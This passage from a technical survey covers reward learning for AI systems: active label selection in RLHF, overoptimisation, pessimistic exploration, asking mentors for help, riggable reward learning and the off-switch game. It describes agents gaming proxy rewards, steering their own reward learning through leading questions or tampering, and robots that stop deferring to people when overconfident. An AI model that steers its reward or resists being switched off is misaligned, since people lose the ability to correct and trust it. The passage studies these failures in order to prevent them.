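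All the curves in the 2024 experiment appeared to level off as labels were added. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward model, a small network on top of frozen features. The 2026 experiment trained the whole reward model, so its curves probably level off at a higher point, but the fitted curve behind the thousandfold projection has no limit below 100 per cent.

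### Labels collected in rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* provides evidence, from a smaller experiment with periodic collection, that fresh labels help regardless of how queries are chosen. The experiment had four rounds, each with new labels on 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The labels came from a reward model with seven billion parameters instead of people. Most results are averages over eight random seeds.

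In the first round, the true reward (as measured by the large model) fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. This held even when the reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 labels, so the improvement did not depend on having more labels. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds, or using them as an ensemble, did worse than pooling when the reward models were small and nearly as well when they were larger.

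The gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four under every design. The gap between the average proxy reward and the average true reward narrowed over the rounds, but the two reward distributions still moved apart when the policy went far from its starting point, a problem not visible in the averages.

Restarting the policy from its original state at the beginning of each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had overoptimised, partly because their entropy had fallen. The periodic variant of Asghari and colleagues uses the safer design, pooling all labels and restarting the policy each time. Their online variants never restart, which makes a safeguard such as the nudge more important.

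### A negative result

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from actively choosing queries. They trained four language models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, using labels from several reward models and from the GPT-5 family. Their active method first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers had the highest entropy, then the answer pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied reward.

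Win rates were no better than with random pairs, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers sampled from the current policy are already so informative that random selection is enough.

Their rule differs from the variance rule, however, because a large implied gap means that the policy already predicts the label with confidence. The label causes a large correction if that prediction is wrong but adds little if it is right. The experiment is therefore evidence against one popular selection rule, but it does not test the method of Asghari and colleagues, which also uses a separate reward model.

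Active selection did help in one case where training was fragile. When the researchers trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, random selection reduced its accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The results for random selection varied greatly between seeds, which suggests that only a few runs collapsed.

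The win rate revealed little about such failures, which is more worrying for this whole line of research. With the weakest judge, some policies won more than 90 per cent of comparisons with their starting model even though their benchmark accuracy had fallen by more than 10 points. Asghari and colleagues measure success by the win rate alone.

### Consulting a stronger judge when the reward model is unsure

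Unlike these selection rules, the method in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) determines whether to ask for a judgement on each pair of answers during training. A fast reward model handles most pairs. When its uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict.

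Their reward model takes both answers at once and estimates the gap between them, so the arbitrary constant in individual rewards never arises. The uncertainty about a pair is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ),

where φ is a vector of features for the pair, λ a scaling constant and Σ the counterpart of H⁻¹ in the Bayesian linear model. The uncertainty therefore responds to unfamiliar pairs and not to evenly matched ones, on which a stronger judge could add little.

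On RewardBench, the researchers compared this rule with sending the same number of pairs to the judge at random. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly:

| Share sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 |

The uncertain pairs also took the judge longer, which suggests that they were harder. Even so, sending the judge 9.2 per cent of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, took 245 seconds and gave slightly better accuracy than sending it 42.5 per cent, chosen at random, which took 541 seconds.

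The benefit was much smaller once the system trained a policy. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the policy scored 28.1 without the judge, 29.8 when the system used the judge on the 18.3 per cent most uncertain pairs, and 28.5 when it used the judge on about as many pairs chosen at random. Two other runs with randomly chosen pairs scored 26.5 and 27.7, below the run without the judge. Using a stronger judge is unlikely to have made the policy worse, so differences of a point or so may well be noise.

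This system comes closest to requesting evidence only when needed, but its reward model is not trained on the judge's verdicts. Xu and colleagues use each verdict for only one policy update, though they mention training the reward model on the verdicts as a natural extension. The reward model's uncertainty about a kind of answer therefore never falls, and the system has to consult the judge again each time a similar pair appears. The threshold also does not depend on whether the verdict could change the update.

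### Asking for the answers to mathematics problems

A label's effect on the next update is easier to calculate when answers are either right or wrong. In mathematics, the label is the correct solution to a problem, and a program can use it to score every attempt at that problem. When no solution is available, developers can treat the most common answer among the policy's attempts as correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that training on such majority votes improves a policy at first and then makes it collapse. Wrong majorities reinforce themselves, and the votes become less accurate as training continues. When the researchers left out the problems with wrong majorities, training stayed stable.

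They then asked which solutions are worth buying. Their training method gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. They measure the value of a label by the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed from the true solution and the other from the majority vote. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts, of which five give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. The distance depends on the true solution:

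| True solution | Distance |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0 |
| 15 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 4.9 |
| None of these | 2.8 |

A label has no value if the majority is right and the most value if the majority is wrong but some attempts are right, because the update then moves towards those attempts instead of away from them. Of the measures in these experiments, this one most directly captures whether a label would change what the policy learns next.

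The distance can't be calculated before the solution is known, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to predict it from features such as the spread of answers and the lengths of the attempts. Their method, CARE, keeps the majority vote for the problems where it looks most reliable. Among the rest, it buys solutions for those with the largest expected distance and drops the others from the batch. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 models of three sizes:

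| Labels | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, most varied answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, largest true distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

With 20 per cent of the labels, CARE comes within about a point of full labelling for the smallest and largest models. It also beats the method that knows the true distances, so its lead cannot come from query choice alone. The other methods with 20 per cent of the labels also train on majority votes, many of them wrong, for the remaining 80 per cent of problems, whereas CARE discards the votes it predicts to be unreliable. The other methods also improved when Wang and colleagues removed the majority votes from their training.

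The fairest test of query choice in the table compares random selection with selection by largest true distance, since both keep all the majority votes. Selecting by distance scored 4.0 points higher than random selection for the largest model and 2.8 higher for the middle one, but gained nothing for the smallest. In a separate test, replacing CARE's second classifier with random selection also lowered its scores. Choosing carefully which problems to label seems to help here, but knowing which unlabelled problems to leave out may help more.

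### Simulated raters and real ones

None of these experiments collected labels from people during training. Asghari and colleagues use the same simulator to supply the labels and to judge the finished policy. If the simulator has a flaw, such as a bias toward confident wording, an efficient learner will find it sooner and score higher by exploiting it. Distinguishing those gains from real improvement would require a separate judge or a panel of people.

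The simulator also removes one of the main risks in learning from people, which is that the reward model may be wrong about how they choose. The simulator's choices follow exactly the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes. Real raters differ in reliability, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Dwaracherla and colleagues argue that their simulator resembles a pool of different raters, because it gave the same label twice for the same pair only about 62 per cent of the time, and they doubt that a single person would be so inconsistent. But random variation around one reward function is simpler than lasting disagreement between groups who want different things.

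Human raters would also slow training down. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 batches, and training has to pause for each one. If raters returned each batch in ten minutes, the pauses would total about 52 hours. Larger batches would reduce the waiting, but more of the labels would describe outputs from an older version of the policy, which brings the method closer to periodic collection.

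Nobody appears to have independently replicated the tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results, and their prompts come from an internal collection. The closest evidence from human labels is an older experiment by Gleave and Irving, in which active selection did no better than random selection, though better uncertainty estimates might have changed the result.

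## Acting safely before the reward is known

In the language-model experiments, a bad trial answer did no harm because only a rater received it. A robot or a software agent, however, may have to act before anyone can judge the result. The optimiser should try behaviour that might be good in order to learn, but it must also stay safe by avoiding behaviour that might be very bad. These aims conflict because behaviour with a very uncertain reward often fits both descriptions.

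### Optimism and pessimism from one posterior

The earlier exploration example had three behaviours, A, B and C, with estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. An optimistic rule adds k standard deviations to each estimate, while a pessimistic rule subtracts them, which gives a lower confidence bound.

Hahami and colleagues also derive β log E[exp(r/β)] as an optimistic counterpart to their pessimistic formula, given earlier. For a normally distributed reward, the optimistic formula adds the variance divided by 2β to the mean, while the pessimistic formula subtracts that amount.

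| Score | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | B |
| Mean − 1 standard deviation | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.0 | A |
| Optimistic formula, β = 0.1 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 5.0 | C |
| Pessimistic formula, β = 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.45 | −5.0 | A |

Both pessimistic rules choose A whatever the value of k or β, because A has the highest estimate and the least uncertainty.

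The pessimistic formula comes from imagining an opponent who can replace the posterior with a worse distribution, but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. A lower β therefore lets the opponent choose a distribution further from the posterior. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, but they note that the two values can differ. With a single value, a developer who lowers β to let the policy move further also makes the scores more pessimistic.

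### What pessimism prevents and what it costs

A policy trained on a pessimistic score gains much less from behaviour that only some members of an ensemble of reward models rate highly. According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues (2024) compared combining an ensemble's scores by the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and found that the last two, which are pessimistic, reduced overoptimisation. Other methods optimise a low quantile of a learned reward distribution, or fine-tune the reward model itself to be pessimistic.

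Although the minimum is more pessimistic than the mean, it can do worse when an ensemble is too small or its members are too alike, because it ignores every score except the lowest. Hahami and colleagues consider the minimum suitable when the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, and otherwise recommend the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Applying the full formula directly to a small ensemble gives scores that are too high on average, so it protects less than the theory suggests. None of these rules penalises an error that all the members share.

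The larger drawback of pessimism is that it can stop the optimiser from learning. Suppose the starting policy gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 0.1. Under the KL penalty, the best policy for the plain estimates produces B 12 per cent of the time. The best policy for the pessimistic scores produces B about once in 1.2 million attempts, even though B has a 35 per cent chance of being better than A. If all labels come from the policy's own behaviour, people almost never judge B, so its standard deviation stays at 0.5 and its pessimistic score never improves. As calculated earlier, an exact answer about B would raise the expected reward of each later use by 0.115, so caution without queries loses about 115 units of expected reward over 1,000 uses.

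Querying a person about B can end the deadlock if they can judge B without the main policy adopting it. The optimiser could send a query whenever an alternative's optimistic score exceeds the pessimistic score of its current choice. With scores set one standard deviation from the estimates, B's optimistic score is 1.3 and A's pessimistic score is 0.9, so B qualifies for a query. If labels reduce B's standard deviation to 0.05 and leave its estimate at 0.8, its optimistic score falls to 0.85, which is below 0.9, and the queries about B can stop.

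### Separate policies for exploring and for deployment

The usual way to resolve the conflict is to explore with one policy and deploy another, more cautious one trained on a lower confidence bound. In the example, raters would judge B and C, and users would receive A until the labels showed that something else was better. This works well for text that only raters read.

Keeping the exploring policy separate also lets developers train it with more disruptive methods. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) trains an exploring policy with its own objective, which keeps changing because behaviour stops being uncertain once the policy has tried it. In a simulated maze without rewards, more and more of the network's neurons became inactive and exploration stalled. Periodically moving the network's parameters partway towards new random values prevented this, and stronger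 resets led to much better coverage of the maze. The resets left the base critic, the network that estimates ordinary value, unchanged. The maze test measured coverage, so it does not show how much a deployed policy would gain.

Having two policies does not prevent harm if the trial actions have real effects. For example, an exploring policy that makes a payment to find out whether the user wanted it has spent the money before it learns the answer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists making a payment among such actions, along with deleting a record, submitting a form and sending a message. An early action can also limit later corrections, and an unchecked assumption at step two can affect every step after it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, adds that the reason to stop may only become apparent once the agent has started using its tools.

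Developers can instead restrict the policy while it explores. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first trains a policy on existing data, with an adjustable target for the results the policy should achieve. It then explores new targets, starting from one known to be safe, before searching for targets with a high reward and deploying the policy. From exploration onwards, the policy stays within a safety threshold with high probability. But developers have to supply the threshold, the first safe target and a limit on how sharply results can change between similar targets. If they don't know what people want, they may not be able to specify a suitable threshold either.

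### Why ordinary regret bounds fail

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever. The agent has no way of telling them apart, so it can do no better than guess.

Most regret theorems exclude such cases, either by giving the agent the fresh starts mentioned earlier or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. Some results instead compare the agent with a better policy only on the states that the agent reaches. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, because no action there would do better.

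A policy can also have low average regret and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If a policy adds a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe at every step, its average regret, measured in chance of catastrophe, is 0.001. But its probability of completing 10,000 steps without a catastrophe is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and require the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows.

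### Caution with nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no one to consult. In each of T rounds, it meets a situation described by n numbers and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing about what acting would have earned. Acting earns at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. The existing policy earns a positive reward in one fully familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there.

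Some caution is provably necessary. If situations come from a distribution whose average distance from the familiar situation is infinite, then for some reward function, an agent that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret.

If every situation lies at distance T, provably no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that average regret approaches zero. Acting might earn 1 every time, or it might earn 1 − LT. An agent that never acts forgoes a total of T in the first case, while a single action loses LT − 1 in the second.

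Their algorithm avoids this by acting only in situations within a distance of ln T and abstaining in all others. It divides the region where it acts into small cells and keeps acting in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm. The rule is pessimistic about unfamiliar situations but optimistic about fairly familiar ones, where a mistake can do only limited harm. With L = 1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, one action can lose at most about 14.

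If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, expected regret grows no faster than

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

up to a constant factor, where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. Average regret then approaches zero, but possibly very slowly. With n = 1 and every constant equal to 1, the first term stays above T until about 25 million rounds. An agent that never acts has a regret of at most T, so until then the bound does not show that learning is worthwhile.

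The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a car in fast traffic. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any single loss in their model stops being catastrophic if T is large enough. A model of permanent harm would need states the agent can never leave.

### Asking a mentor before acting

A mentor can provide evidence about a dangerous action without anyone having to try it. In the simplest arrangement, the agent asks what to do in its current state and the mentor chooses the action. This answer is a demonstration, whereas most of the methods described so far use comparisons and ratings.

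Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with pessimism. Their agent keeps a posterior over world-models, each of which predicts both observations and rewards, and another posterior over how the mentor behaves. At each step it does the following:

1. Take the most probable world-models until together they cover a share ρ of the posterior.
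2. Find the policy with the best worst-case return over those models.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor, and calculate the return the mentor would get.
4. Let the mentor act if that return exceeds the worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case return is zero. Otherwise follow the pessimistic policy.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the expected return of the pessimistic policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. Their safety theorem covers any event E that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

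(1 − ρ) / (c_E · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a copy of the true model in which all rewards are zero after E, and c_E is the prior probability of the copy divided by w. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no amount of experience can rule out the copy. If the copy is among the models that the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case return of zero. The agent then prefers another action or turns to the mentor.

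Developers therefore don't have to list the possible disasters, or even recognise one immediately. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, keeping the probability of E below 1 per cent requires a ρ of 0.99999. A long period in which the mentor takes every action can raise the probability of the true model. If that probability reaches 0.5, a ρ of 0.9995 is enough.

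The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid unprecedented improvements as well as unprecedented disasters, unless the mentor causes them. It can still do better than the mentor in familiar ways. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads earns a reward of 1, tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

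These results assume that the true world-model and the mentor's policy are among the candidates, and that the rewards the agent observes stay above some positive minimum. The performance results don't establish how long learning takes, and computing the posterior is infeasible in complex environments.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid the posterior by assuming that what the agent learns in one state applies to similar states. If the mentor chose an action in one state, using it in another adds at most a constant L times the distance between the states to the chance of catastrophe. They prove that this assumption alone is too weak. If the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of time steps T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the states into more and more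 small regions, with the correct action alternating between them, and the agent never asks about most of these regions.

Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The algorithm in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues works as follows:

1. Predict the mentor's action from earlier answers.
2. If no sufficiently similar state is on record in which the mentor chose the predicted action, ask the mentor, follow the answer and add it to the record.
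3. Otherwise take the predicted action, but ask at random now and then to improve later predictions.

The agent can still predict wrongly, but it only acts on a wrong prediction when the mentor chose the same action in a similar state. If "similar" means within a distance ε, each mistake adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. The total added risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of mistakes. Over T steps, the bounds are

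added risk: L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)
queries: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ),

up to constant factors. Here n is the number of dimensions of the state, d measures the complexity of the mentor's possible policies, and D is the greatest distance between the states that the agent meets. The constant σ is now a measure of how widely the states are spread, and is small if they can be concentrated in a small region. Plaut and colleagues also prove that the total reward lost relative to the mentor is at most about T times the added risk, even if the agent's actions have permanent effects and it never restarts.

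The table gives the powers of T alone for a million steps:

| Dimensions of the state | Queries | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |

Even in one dimension, including log T (about 14) raises the risk from 3 to 44 per cent. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can learn safely while querying less often over time, but it is less useful for setting a query budget. The algorithm also needs exact distances between states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

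The agent learns only from the mentor's actions and never observes a reward, so an error in a reward model cannot mislead it. However, the agent is guaranteed only to perform close to the mentor's level. An optimiser meant to do better than people still needs evidence about the reward.

Safety also depends on what the mentor is asked to do. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who only watches and intervenes may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if that mentor would never have taken those actions. Asking a person to approve a plan, or to compare two plans on paper, has the same weakness.

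### Keeping options open

An optimiser that expects more evidence can also put off irreversible choices. This is useful when sources of evidence about the reward conflict, as when people say they prefer one thing and then choose another. A good policy would then earn a reasonable reward under each source, keep its options open in case more information arrives, and ask questions when it needs the answers.

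These aims depend on one another. Suppose the assistant that books journeys has to buy a train ticket but doesn't know whether the traveller prefers to leave in the morning or the evening. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the traveller prefers the morning. The right train is worth 10 and the wrong one 2. A ticket that can be changed later costs an extra 1. Without an answer, the assistant would keep a flexible ticket for the morning train.

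| Ticket | Traveller prefers morning | Traveller prefers evening | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, morning | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Fixed, evening | 2 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Flexible, no answer arrives | 9 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Flexible, answer arrives in time | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

A pessimistic rule that ignores future answers buys a fixed ticket, because that guarantees a reward of 2, while the flexible ticket guarantees only 1 without an answer. The traveller then can't change the ticket later. If an answer is certain to arrive in time, the flexible ticket guarantees 9. If the answer arrives with probability q, the flexible ticket has an expected reward of 6.6 + 2.4q, which is higher than that of the fixed morning ticket when q is above 42 per cent. An assistant that buys the flexible ticket but never asks the traveller wastes the extra cost.

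Waiting can also close options. If the assistant postpones the purchase until the traveller replies, both trains may sell out. The number of options left open also doesn't measure their value. If every plausible reward function favours the morning train, a flexible ticket adds a cost of 1 and no benefit, however many other trains it allows the traveller to take.

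## Keeping the policy from steering what it learns about the reward

An assistant that asks a traveller which train to book can also affect the answer. Suppose again that the traveller prefers the morning with probability 0.7, and that the right train is worth 10 and the wrong one 2. Evening trains are now slower, so an evening train is worth only 6 even to someone who prefers the evening. A neutral question always gets a truthful answer. A leading question, which makes the morning train sound better, gets the answer "morning" 95 per cent of the time. If the assistant takes every answer at face value and books accordingly, the average rewards are:

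| Question | Reward under the learned preference | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Leading | 9.8 | 7.8 |

The leading question makes some travellers who prefer the evening say "morning", and a morning preference is easier to satisfy. An optimiser that maximises the reward it will have learned by the end therefore favours the leading question, even though it leaves travellers worse off.

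To seek information honestly, the assistant must allow for the question's effect on the answer when it updates its beliefs. Everyone who prefers the morning answers "morning" to the leading question, but so do 83 per cent of those who prefer the evening. By Bayes' rule, the answer "morning" raises the probability of a morning preference only from 70 to 74 per cent. Averaged over both possible answers, the probability is still 70 per cent. The assistant now expects 7.8 from the leading question and 8.8 from the neutral one, so it asks the neutral one.

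### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function and optimises it in the same run. Its actions and observations form a history h. A learning process ρ maps each complete history to a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The value of a policy π is then

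V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

The reward function learned at the end scores the whole history, including the actions that helped determine it. A policy can therefore raise V either by behaving well under a given reward function or by producing a history that leads to one that is easier to satisfy.

The researchers define two properties that limit this, using the agent's prior over possible environments μ. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule η links environments to reward functions, so that

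P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h).

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The environment here includes any facts about people that determine the reward.

For the weaker property, let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R be the average reward function after a complete history. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history h_m, the sum

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π) e(h)

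is the same for every policy π. In other words, no policy can shift the expected outcome of learning. The leading question fails this test when the assistant takes answers at face value, because it moves the expected probability of a morning preference from 0.7 to 0.95.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable because, whatever an agent does, its expected belief about its environment after an observation equals its belief before. An unriggable process can still be influenceable.

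### Asking a parent for career advice

In the paper's main example, a child has two candidate reward functions, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. The banker reward pays 10 and the doctor reward pays 1, whichever parent the child asks. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles which reward function applies. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what it believes about its parents:

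- If the parents are certain to agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor", the process is uninfluenceable. Either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent independently says "banker" half the time, the process is unriggable, because the choice of parent does not change the odds. But it is influenceable. Where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", nothing settles the right career until the child picks a parent.
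- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

Suppose that asking the mother incurs a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. In the riggable case, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet this choice gives up reward with certainty under every candidate, since asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward.

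Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that, for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the optimal policy does it, without changing the structure of the learning process. A riggable process may therefore cause no such loss with its current candidate rewards but cause one with others.

An unriggable process can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but after the swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. The test for unriggability averages over reward functions, so it does not detect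 a change in which reward goes with which side.

The paper also proves a partial converse. Given a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after each history, and so the same optimal behaviour. The chess process has such a counterpart too, so being uninfluenceable in the formal sense does not guarantee sensible behaviour. The rule η also has to link environments to what people want. When the parents answer independently and both would say "banker", the researchers' counterpart uses 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which nobody would choose as a description of the child's interests.

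### Repairs and what they require in advance

One repair replaces the learned reward with the reward that the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy π₀:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's actual behaviour does not appear in this formula, so the process is uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write its own reward there. If its goal were instead the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, it would gain nothing by doing so.

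They tested this counterfactual agent in a small grid, where it could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracted 0.1 from the reward. The default policy was to visit the mother, so her answer defined the true reward. The standard agent learned from whichever parent it reached first, and averaged the two reward functions if it reached neither.

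| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward by its own measure | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Certain to agree, answer unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

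In the first case, the standard agent makes a detour to ask a question whose answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids asking because the predictable answer would give it the harder goal. The researchers had to decide that the mother's answer counts as correct, and the results show the harm from steering under that assumption.

Another fix adds a correction to the learned reward after each action, so that the expected reward function stays constant. This makes the learning process unriggable but still influenceable, so the chess agent would still swap its rewards. The correction can also create combinations such as 1.5R − 0.5R′, under which the agent gains by lowering the candidate reward R′.

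Both repairs require developers to settle a lot before training starts. Developers have to choose a default policy and define "asking" and "parent" in terms of things the system can observe. The agent also needs a good enough model of the world to work out what would have happened under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for an optimiser meant to accept corrections during training. A modest approximation would be to fix in advance who judges, how the questions are worded and what the judges see, and leave only the choice of behaviours to the optimiser.

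*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to analyse related cases. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) classifies an agent's influence over the users who train its reward model as feedback tampering. It describes the solutions in that line of work as removing the causal links that make tampering useful.

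### Assistance games

Instead of repairing a faulty learning process, developers can define the problem so that the reward is a fixed unknown from the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Before play begins, a parameter θ is drawn from a prior that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step both players act, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward,

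R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot. Since θ never changes, the robot cannot gain by altering it. If the robot also models the person correctly, its learning is uninfluenceable, with θ as one of the facts about the environment.

Asking has value in such a game even without a bonus for curiosity. In the train example, a neutral question raises the expected reward from 7.6 to 8.8. The person gains from teaching for the same reason.

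The paper shows how teaching changes behaviour in an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so giving up 0.02 in the demonstration gains 4.1 later. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

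A robot that expected the person to work as if alone would infer from one of each that θ was exactly 0.5. The right inference therefore depends on what the person would have done under every other value of θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence a distinctive feature of assistance games. Similarly, a person who exaggerates a preference when labelling, to correct the policy faster, will mislead a reward model that assumes plain Bradley–Terry choices.

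Solving these games is also hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the search for the best pair of strategies to a planning problem for a single agent, but their solution assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their strategies beforehand. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person knows everything relevant to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor, and also relaxes the assumption that the person acts rationally. The method can solve larger problems, though they are still far smaller than training a language model.

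### When deference ends too early

An agent in an assistance game defers to a person only while it expects to gain from doing so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this with a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off or propose an action and let a person decide. Acting brings the person a reward U, which the robot does not know, and switching off brings 0. If the person allows the action with probability p(U), the gain from deferring is

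Δ = E[p(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A fully rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Deferring to that person is therefore never worse than not deferring, and it is better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the assistant is about to make a purchase worth 10 if the traveller wants it and −20 if not, and it puts the probability that the purchase is unwanted at 10 per cent. Buying immediately is worth 7 on average, and asking a traveller who never errs is worth 9. If the traveller gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 9 − 11e, so the assistant should ask as long as e is below 18 per cent. But if the assistant wrongly puts the probability that the purchase is unwanted at only 1 per cent, it will ask only if e is below 2 per cent. Its overconfidence therefore stops it from asking a traveller whose error rate is between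 2 and 18 per cent, even though it should.

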